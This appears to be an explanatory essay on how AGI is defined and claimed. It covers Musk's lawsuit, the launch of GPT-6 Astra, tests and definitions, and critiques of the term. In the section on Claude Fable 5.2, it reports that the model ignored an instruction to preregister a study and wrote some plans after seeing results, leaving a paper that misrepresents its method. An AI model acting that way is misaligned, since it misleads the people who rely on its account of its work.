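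Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, tried to get a court to declare that AGI had arrived. In a complaint filed in San Francisco in February 2024, he asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore did not cover it. The request was part of a wider complaint that OpenAI had put profit ahead of its mission. Musk withdrew the suit that June, before the court had ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI, and sued again in federal court in August.

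A judge who took up the question would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means, and each party would have offered the reading that suited it. Musk's position was weak on the facts, since GPT-4 could do very little work without supervision and later scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. But the suit showed that a definition written as a mission statement could end up before a judge.

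### "Welcome to the AGI era"

In March 2026, Jensen Huang claimed that AGI had been achieved, using Lex Fridman's definition of an AI that builds a company worth $1 billion. According to Fortune, Fridman had asked whether this could happen within the next five to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported from the press briefing that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He said of the arrival of AGI that "it might be about this model", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

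Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said "we're into the AGI era now", but thought the model to "cross most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that it hadn't happened that way.

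If AGI arrives when AI systems meet most people's private thresholds for it, the way to find out is an opinion poll, a method Turing dismissed as absurd.

Reports conflict on whether OpenAI itself claimed to have built AGI. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) wrote that the company says Astra probably marks the onset of AGI, and quoted the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) attributed the claim to Brockman and gave OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. The two outlets covered the same briefing but cited different OpenAI definitions of AGI.

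Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes an exchange from The New Stack in which a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The opening of OpenAI's launch post called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and listed its benchmark results, but made no claim about AGI.

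It seems that OpenAI's president claimed AGI as a personal opinion, at a company event, and that the company got the headlines without making a formal claim that anyone could hold it to. His colleagues did not sound as if they were announcing AGI either. Days before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in "An Alien Mind", an essay published to accompany the release, that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

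On Sunday 6 September, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang posted that "AGI has arrived" and credited the 100,000 Nvidia chips that had trained Astra. He had deleted an earlier version of the post that put the number at 300,000. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang did not mention a company worth $1 billion this time. He had adopted Fridman's definition of AGI when he made the same claim in March, but he gave no definition in September.

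### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, responded within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and that the post was an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does, since Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't make him wrong. Marcus's complaint about the missing definition is more serious, because no one can check Huang's claim without one.

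Marcus has his own standard, a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. Roytburg gives three: laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing a screenplay good enough to win an Oscar. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) adds the scoring rule, under which success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

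The list is more concrete than most definitions, but its tasks imply very different reference groups. Nearly every adult laughs at the right moments, but hardly anyone could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Allowing two failures helps only if no more than two of the tasks are that hard. Forrester, a consultancy, reasonably objects that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI. It also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by switching to the list after helping to write the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the list dates from the end of 2024, before that definition and long before Astra.

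The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. His objection is close to Chollet's criterion, under which AGI has arrived when nobody can find such tasks any more. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that the claims about Astra had serious flaws when judged by OpenAI's own definitions.

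Before Astra came out, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had objected more generally in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Siegler asked why his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport if AGI had arrived.

Share prices reflect the judgment of people who lose money when they are wrong, but they are hard to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares of CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Astra's release might help OpenAI at the expense of its rivals, for example, without anybody revising their view of AI as a whole.

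Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that real interest rates are a better signal. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand higher rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to real rates. If investors believed AI executives who talk about 10% annual growth, real rates should be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres. Astra added very little. He also cited a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT, in which yields on long-term government bonds typically fell by over a tenth of a point when a major model came out.

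Interest rates are good evidence that investors do not expect explosive economic growth, but weaker evidence about AGI, because they respond to expected growth and not to what a system can do. A machine could meet a cognitive definition of AGI and still add little to growth for years if people kept doing the jobs it was able to do.

### Astra against the definitions

Neither Brockman nor Huang specified a test, as the AGI Society points out. The society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on AGI, published its comparison of Astra with a long list of proposed tests on 10 September. It starts from the premise that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The main definitions give these results:

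| Definition | What it requires of Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not met |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on all ten mental abilities | Not tested, probably not met |
| Learning efficiency | Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Met on one set of games, otherwise not tested |
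| Levels of AGI ("Competent") | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Not tested |

Astra is more autonomous than earlier models. It operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, so it doesn't need a special connection to each program. Franzen reports that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% and took 75 minutes per task.

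But the charter's definition also requires Astra to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the tests of paid work don't show that it does. Astra matched the professional on about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and OpenAI's launch announcement gave no GDPval score. The Remote Labor Index has an unusual mix of projects, so it can't settle the question for desk work. If "economically valuable work" includes nursing and building, though, Astra plainly doesn't meet the definition.

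The plural in "highly autonomous systems" could help OpenAI a little, because the company could reasonably count two models together. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model generated the proof, while Astra formalised and checked it, and regards this as a reason not to credit Astra with the discovery. Even if both models are counted under the charter's wording, mathematical ability alone would not show that they outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

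Hendrycks and colleagues had not published scores for Astra by August 2026. To count as AGI under their ability-profile definition, Astra would need full marks in every ability, so one clear weakness would rule it out. The most likely one is long-term memory storage. Forrester, which views Astra favourably, says that what the model learned while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games "dies with the run".

Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery suggested that the real threshold might be a model that keeps learning, and asked whether writing things down was enough. Brockman called the mechanism a detail. He said the system should be able to learn from its user and adapt, either by changing the model itself or by keeping a scratchpad of notes. He thought scratchpads had worked unreasonably well. Burnell and colleagues would probably count such notes as memory and Hendrycks and colleagues would not, so Brockman's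 belief that "we're there" depends partly on taking one side of a dispute that researchers have not resolved.

Astra's case for being AGI is strongest on learning efficiency because of its results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, although ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. The games are also relevant to the Marcus-Brundage list, which includes mastering a new video game within hours. Tom's Hardware says Astra can finish *Portal* in a few hours, but that is a poor test of learning something new because players have been writing guides to the game since it came out in 2007.

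Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale has no fixed set of tasks, so nobody can say for certain where Astra belongs on it. Astra must be well above "Competent" in some areas, given its score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Its scores of 72.6% on computer tasks and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, are harder to place because the scale compares a system with skilled adults, and a percentage of correct answers does not show how many of those adults it would beat.

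The AGI Society's comparison supports the "not tested" entries in the table. The society writes that several proposed dimensions of general intelligence "have not been directly evaluated on GPT-6 Astra". It cites evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain from its design.

Forrester is the exception in declaring that AGI has arrived. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools. It also predicted four stages, starting with "competent" AGI. Forrester's reviewers found that Astra clearly builds tools, since it wrote its own Python libraries while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. They thought it barely qualified on learning and called collaboration "the thin leg".

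Publishing the criteria a year in advance was a good practice that few others have followed. But Forrester's first stage of AGI requires much less than its definition of AGI does. A "competent AGI" has to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which removes both the generality and the autonomy. For example, a tax program supervised by an accountant is at least effective in a specific domain. Google DeepMind's "Competent" level has the same name but requires far more.

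### A user's verdict on Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked on his blog, One Useful Thing, whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was AGI. He defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer. He pointed out that this excludes physical work, work with other people, and most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks. His definition is therefore easier to meet than the charter's, even though it compares AI with experts.

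Mollick then gave Fable a series of large assignments, with these results:

| Assignment | What Fable produced | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a small USB keyboard with lights into a game console | Six playable games on the first attempt | Nothing that Mollick reports |
| Launch a business earning $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month | A plan for a newsletter about upcoming public works, based on the agendas of 201 local governments | Mollick stopped before it began trading |
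| Recreate a notoriously hard 1941 literature course by W. H. Auden | A website covering 35 major works | The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was childish |
| Do original research on entrepreneurship | A paper on how registration fees affect the number of new companies | It was 182 pages long and Fable never preregistered the study |

In the research paper, Fable estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same percentage when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Other records of business activity didn't change to match, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, and it took less than an hour of his time. But he couldn't publish it as it stood. Fable had responded to every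 criticism by adding another analysis and had never cut anything.

The missing preregistration is the most worrying failure. Mollick had told Fable to preregister its hypothesis and methods, which means publicly committing to them before looking at the results. Fable kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. The paper would have misled readers who trusted it about how the research was done, and Mollick says that no human, himself included, has fully checked the findings.

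Mollick concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI". Simple errors and hallucinations were no longer the main problem, but Fable lacked judgement about its own work. It didn't notice that a website was dull or a paper was too long until someone told it. Mollick admits he can't always tell whether this was a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or a poor instruction from him.

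Mollick's test was informal. He chose the tasks, was the only human judge for most of them, and compared Fable with experts and students from memory instead of giving them the same assignments. He also stopped the business at the point where it would have become most informative. He estimates that he could make a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week, which is far more than 20 minutes a month. But unlike Huang, he told readers what he meant by AGI, so they can see how he reached "almost" and disagree with it.

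### Who wrote the test, and who can change it

Aguilera Briones argues that when somebody claims AGI has arrived, the public should examine the institutions behind the definition as well as its content. He proposes an audit with five parts:

1. Who wrote the definition?
2. What do they gain or lose from the verdict?
3. Who certifies that a system meets it?
4. Can outsiders verify the result or appeal against it?
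5. Who may revise the definition, and what do they have to disclose when they do?

He doesn't turn the answers into a score, because a label such as "partly independent" would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. He also stresses that an interested party can write a good definition. He compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which people would be right to distrust whatever its technical merits.

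The definitions and tests that people have applied to Astra, together with the old Microsoft contract, give roughly these answers:

| Definition or test | Author | Interest in the verdict | Who certifies | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | OpenAI | Sales, investment and reputation | Nobody specified | OpenAI |
| Microsoft contract, October 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Exclusive rights and revenue payments | OpenAI, then an expert panel | The two companies |
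| Ability profile | Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly reputation | Any competent grader | Its authors |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | Demand for its tests | ARC Prize, using private games | ARC Prize |
| Levels of AGI | Google DeepMind researchers | Their employer sells AI models | Nobody specified | Its authors |
| Marcus-Brundage list | Marcus and Brundage | A bet, and their reputations as forecasters | Presumably the two of them | Presumably the two of them |
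| Forrester's stages | Forrester | Sales of reports and advice | Forrester | Forrester |

Everyone who supplied a definition in the table has something at stake. Even among the sceptics, Marcus would lose a bet if AI passed his test in time, and ARC Prize would need a new purpose if it accepted that AGI had arrived. The Microsoft contract had the best arrangements for certification, with an independent panel and two parties who each had a reason to watch the other. But it also had the least transparent definition, and the two companies could agree to abolish the procedure at any time.

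How a definition of AGI may be revised is a separate problem from who writes it. Aguilera Briones wants whoever writes the definition to fix a threshold in advance, record any changes, and apply them only to future results. OpenAI's charter does well on the first requirement, because its wording has stayed the same since at least March 2019, according to Willison. But stable wording is little help if the company's president can announce an "AGI era" without referring to the charter.

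Aguilera Briones says a government can safely borrow somebody else's definition of AGI for a law or a purchasing rule if it can audit the definition, help revise it, certify results locally and abandon the definition if it stops serving the public. He calls this capacity "definitional sovereignty". Transferring the decision from a foreign laboratory to a domestic ministry or a national champion would not be enough, because those bodies have interests too, and the audit should apply equally to them.

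It should also apply to Aguilera Briones's own framework. He chose which definitions to examine and scored them himself, and he acknowledges that others need to try the procedure before anyone can call it reliable.

He also states that the framework is designed for public yes-or-no verdicts, such as those that trigger a regulation or end a contract, and that other purposes call for different standards. A regulator who wants an early warning should accept some false alarms, because reacting late to a dangerous system could be much worse than reacting early to a harmless one. A court deciding whether Microsoft had lost its licence could not accept false alarms as readily, because one would have transferred a fortune from one company to the other.

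## The case for dropping or replacing the term

Aguilera Briones wants better procedures for deciding whether AGI has arrived, but other researchers would rather drop the question. Some think general intelligence doesn't exist, and some think the term was useful until AI got close to general intelligence. Others object that nothing in particular would happen on the day somebody built AGI, or that treating AGI as a goal disguises political choices as technical ones. These objections are largely independent, so one can accept any of them and reject the rest.

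### Is any intelligence general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, argue that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists. In their view, evolution equipped humans for the tasks that mattered to survival, and we can't perceive our blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Programs that play far better than Carlsen are no longer difficult to write, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess and that he is good only by human standards.

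Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition that takes human ability as its standard doesn't describe general intelligence, and for this reason they reject the definitions of Hendrycks, Chollet and others as inconsistent. They also reject definitions that cover every possible task, arguing from the No Free Lunch theorem that these are infeasible.

Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods perform equally well on average, a result he first published in the 1990s. Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day, and a program has to predict the fourth day from the first three. There are 16 possible four-day histories. Whatever happens in the first three days, two histories remain, one in which the lamp is on the next day and one in which it is off. If all 16 are equally likely, a program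 that predicts that patterns will continue and a program that predicts that they will break will both be right half the time.

Wolpert's own example compares two scientists who try several prediction methods on test data. One adopts the method that did best, and the other adopts the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well on new data. In practice, people would still prefer the first scientist's approach, because nobody thinks the real world is a random draw from all possible worlds.

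The theorem therefore matters only if its assumption holds. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that when every search problem in a set is equally likely, the theorem holds if and only if shuffling the answers of any problem in the set produces another problem in the set. Someone looking for the highest point in a country by measuring the altitude of one place at a time should search uphill, because high ground is usually next to other high ground. If somebody shuffled the altitudes, a mountain peak might end up beside a beach, and searching uphill would be useless. The theorem applies only if the shuffled countries are as likely as the real ones. Igel and Toussaint say that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

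In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) call the assumption absurd for real situations and add that it would make general learning futile, which contradicts experience. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence formula avoids the assumption by giving simple environments more weight, so the theorem is a poor reason for calling their definition infeasible.

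Experiments also suggest that different real problems have something in common. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned from the data, although it looked nothing like a photograph. Goldblum and colleagues' explanation is that real data tends to follow fairly simple rules, and neural networks are biased toward simple rules even before training.

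Wolpert would caution that showing the world isn't random doesn't show which learning method suits it. The theorem doesn't rule out a general learner in our world, but somebody still has to build and test one.

A better argument from Goldfeder and colleagues is that resources are limited. A system that uses computing power to fold laundry has less left for folding proteins, and training on one task can make a system worse at another. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. They may well be right that specialists will usually beat generalists, but most definitions of AGI require only human-level performance. A system could match a well-educated adult at everything and still be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an exception for a system that sends each task to the right specialised part, which would look to a user like one general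 system.

### Hassabis's reply

LeCun had already called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he means that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He also finds it amazing that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

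Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people's time and memory are always limited, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Each side uses a meaning of "general" that makes its conclusion easy to reach. Hassabis's is too generous, because an old desktop computer with enough time and memory could also compute anything computable, and no one thinks it is generally intelligent. LeCun's is too strict, since people call a hospital general if it treats most of what patients bring to it, even though it does nothing outside medicine. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is stronger than his theoretical point. People have learned calculus and built aeroplanes, which their ancestors never needed to do, so humans can evidently adapt to tasks well beyond those that evolution selected for.

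### Can anyone measure Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence?

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the term AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't. The paper praises specialisation, but its definition of SAI requires more breadth than most definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter.

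Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a system acquires new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call it general and don't want to measure progress against people. The second position is hard to maintain, because nobody can tell whether a system exceeds humans without knowing how well humans do.

Speed alone is also a misleading measure. Suppose two systems learn to prepare Danish tax returns. One has never seen the rules and takes two days, while the other studied them in training and takes ten minutes. The second system adapts faster, but the first may be the better learner. Chollet's formula corrects for earlier knowledge, but SAI's metric, as stated, doesn't.

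The results from different tasks then need combining:

| | Days to learn bookkeeping | Days to learn welding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 30 | 15.5 |
| System B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

System B is faster on average, but system A would win if bookkeeping counted three times as much as welding. Which system wins depends on how useful each task is, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined. They suggest it could be based on economic value or the agreement of society, and say that the choice is largely separate from their argument, but the measurement depends on it. Testers could time a system on a sample of new tasks, much as ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, but they couldn't say whether the system was an SAI. Goldfeder and colleagues also fault OpenAI's definition because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but their own criterion, "any task humans can do", has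 the same problem.

### A term that has stopped being useful

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a more practical complaint in a 2026 essay. She argued that AGI was a useful term when every real system did one narrow thing, such as filtering spam or reading postcodes, because it pointed towards something much broader and the details didn't matter. People could also expect the differences between definitions to become unimportant. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

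AI has improved unevenly across tasks, so it can meet different definitions of AGI years apart. Suppose it meets three of them in 2026, 2029 and 2040. In 2000, all three dates were decades away, so it made little difference which definition a speaker meant. In 2027, AGI would be one year in the past, two years away or 13 years away, depending on the definition.

Toner compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud that today's systems have entered. One person may use "AGI" for OpenAI's o3 with tools, another for AI that could run a civilisation without people, and another for a conscious machine that works like a brain. Even one person's usage can change. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. He now thinks they still cannot learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

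The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends the term by comparing AGI to a region with vague borders, which is clear as a direction from far away and ambiguous only on arrival. This is a good defence of how people used the term in 2005. It is less helpful now, because contracts, laws and headlines begin to depend on the term on arrival, when its meaning is ambiguous. A law that depends on the term has to define where AGI begins, just as a tax on alpine land would have to define where the Alps begin.

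For people who want to say only that AI still has a long way to go, Toner suggests "superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways. She admits that this term is also vague, but thinks superintelligence is far enough away for the term to indicate a general direction. One of her readers replied that its meaning was already starting to drift too. If so, the term will probably be useful only until AI gets closer to superintelligence.

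### Would anything happen on the day?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that better definitions of AGI would miss the point. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could see whether their bomb had exploded, and its use affected the world immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that if AGI were such a momentous milestone, it should be obvious when somebody has built it. They expect that it won't be obvious, and that AGI won't have an immediate effect on the world.

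Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that new technology takes a long time to spread. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to change the economy, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. They expect the same of AI, and they expect people to keep moving to tasks that machines haven't taken over. They also think a country gains little from building AGI a few months before its rivals if using it well takes decades.

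They argue that the charter's definition describes the state of the world, not an AI system. An AI can't outperform medical researchers, for example, unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which it shouldn't. On this view, people can only decide in retrospect whether a system was AGI.

American payroll data have so far fitted this account, but they cover less than four years since ChatGPT came out, which is too short a period to test a theory about what happens over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also overstate their case when they write that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still attached consequences to such a declaration when their essay came out.

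The serious challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that AI might speed up its own development. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become capable enough to make their objections irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because AI research also depends on money, computing power and real-world data, but they accept that they could be wrong and want early-warning systems for self-improvement. They point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI.

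In 2025 the two camps wrote an essay together for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and found more agreement than they expected. The essay defines "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if anyone develops and deploys such systems within a decade, the world will not be normal at all. But they think strong AGI would need long experience of the real world, so they doubt that a company could build it in a laboratory and expect AI to reach that level slowly, if at all.

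A government might still want a threshold that triggers safeguards, even if AI's effects don't jump suddenly when a system crosses it. The police need a legal alcohol limit, though drivers don't suddenly become dangerous at that level. But AGI would be a bad threshold. A system that could design new computer viruses might fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test because it lacked long-term memory, and the safeguards would then come too late. A threshold for dangerous abilities, or for how much AI research a system can do unaided, would work much better. The joint essay also recommends independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring for rapid AI progress in secret, none of which requires a definition of AGI.

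### What the goal leaves out

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors, describes six "traps" that the pursuit of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they have the same aim. Vague aims also encourage bad science, because an experimenter who never specified what would count as failure can present almost any result as progress.

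The word "general" has a similar problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the number of tasks a model can do, the variety of data it accepts, and how it performs on data it has never seen. They use the term "generality debt" for promising a general system in order to put off deciding what it should be good at. Somebody still has to make that decision, and it may take more work later.

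Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that definitions of AGI present value judgements as technical facts. For example, a laboratory might have enough money to improve either its bookkeeping software or a device that helps deaf people follow conversations, but not both. The bookkeeping software would probably count for more under a definition based on paid work, while the device would count for more under one that values help for people with disabilities. No experiment could show which definition is right. They add that a few large companies make most of these choices, because few others can afford the computing power, and that the people affected have little say. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly contends that the promise of AGI is skewing public debates about how AI affects society.

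"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. It takes seriously the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better, and it credits Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" with separating some of the disagreements. It allows that such efforts may succeed, but argues that the words "intelligence" and "general" attract hype however carefully anyone defines them.

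The paper is convincing that these problems exist, but less convincing that the term AGI causes them. Researchers also chase benchmark scores in areas that have nothing to do with AGI, and the paper doesn't measure how much the term adds. If the field must have a unifying goal, the paper suggests "the support and benefit of human beings", which is no more specific than AGI. This goal does have the advantage of obviously raising political questions, such as which human beings should benefit.

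### Ambiguous, or essentially contested?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think disagreement is always a fault. They cite research on privacy, where argument about the concept has helped people adapt it to new technology. That research describes privacy as an "essentially contested concept", an idea the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in 1956. Competent speakers argue endlessly about such concepts, even when nobody is confused, because people who apply the word are also making a value judgement. For example, people who call something "art" are usually praising it.

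Aguilera Briones applies Gallie's idea to AGI. He finds that "intelligence", and with it "general intelligence", has several of the properties that Gallie described, but he leaves open whether it has all of them. The main conditions he discusses give mixed results:

| Condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word expresses a judgement of value | Mostly, since building AGI counts as a great achievement even among people who fear it |
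| It has several parts that people can rank differently | Yes, including breadth, skill, autonomy and learning |
| New cases can change how people apply it | Yes, as Vinyals's change of mind suggests |
| Rival users know that others dispute it | Usually, though some announcements of AGI give no definition at all |
| The rivals recognise a shared example | Doubtful |

The shared example is the hardest of Gallie's conditions for AGI to meet. People who argue about art can point to works that nearly everyone accepts as art, but there is no machine that everyone accepts as AGI. The human mind is the best candidate, and it fits Gallie's account well because much of the dispute is about which of its features matter. But LeCun and his co-authors deny that the human mind is general. The term's history doesn't provide an agreed example either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that flexibility in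 the real world has historically been central to AGI, while Gubrud's original definition was about replacing people in industrial and military work.

Another way to test whether a disagreement comes only from an ambiguous word is to fix the word's meaning and see what disagreement remains. "Billion" used to mean a million million to some people and a thousand million to others, and once a speaker said which they meant, there was nothing left to dispute. The same method works for much of the argument about AGI. If people said "charter AGI", "ability-profile AGI" or "learning AGI" instead of just "AGI", they could agree that a system was one and not another, and use tests to settle the unclear cases.

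They would still disagree about which of the three should trigger a law, attract research money or justify a headline. Aguilera Briones describes explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of deliberately replacing a vague everyday concept with a precise one for a particular purpose. Temperature, for example, is a precise replacement for warmth. Two people in an office can agree that it is 19 degrees and still disagree about whether it is warm enough.

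The term "AGI" therefore seems to be both an ambiguous description and a contested title. A stipulated definition is enough for forecasters and testers, who only need to know what to look for, but it won't end the argument over who has built "real" AGI, because the winner gets prestige and possibly money.

### Terms that name one thing

Toner recommends that people who expect AI to change the world at some point should name the milestone they have in mind. Several narrower terms are available, and each gives something up:

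| Term | What it names | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did | A verdict before the change has happened |
| Powerful AI | Expert abilities, together with the freedom to act on the internet and direct people | A clear line between what AI can do and what people let it do |
| Automated coder | AI that can do all the programming at an AI company | Information about any other work |
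| Fully automated AI research | AI that needs no people to develop better AI | Information about the rest of the economy |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | Early warning |

"Transformative AI" names the effect that many people care about, regardless of which mental abilities produce it. But evidence of that effect, such as employment statistics, arrives late. The term is also ambiguous. Ben Mann uses it for AI that passes his hiring test, which could happen well before anything like an industrial revolution.

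Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His description includes proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, but also ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the first two are abilities of the system, while the others depend on what its owners allow. Under Amodei's description, a company could build a system with every ability on his list and still not have powerful AI, because it refused to connect the system to the internet.

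An automated coder is much easier to test, since a company can check whether it still needs programmers. The term is useful to people who worry about self-improvement, because programming is a large part of AI research. But it isn't the only part, so much more code might bring only slightly faster progress, as with the developers on GitHub.

Narrower terms also leave some of the same questions of definition open. "Fully automated" AI research could mean that people do none of the work, or that they still approve the budget and choose the goals. Toner, following the researcher Ajeya Cotra, therefore suggests describing vivid events instead, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Such an event would be hard to dispute, but it would come long after most of the decisions that people want a definition of AGI for.
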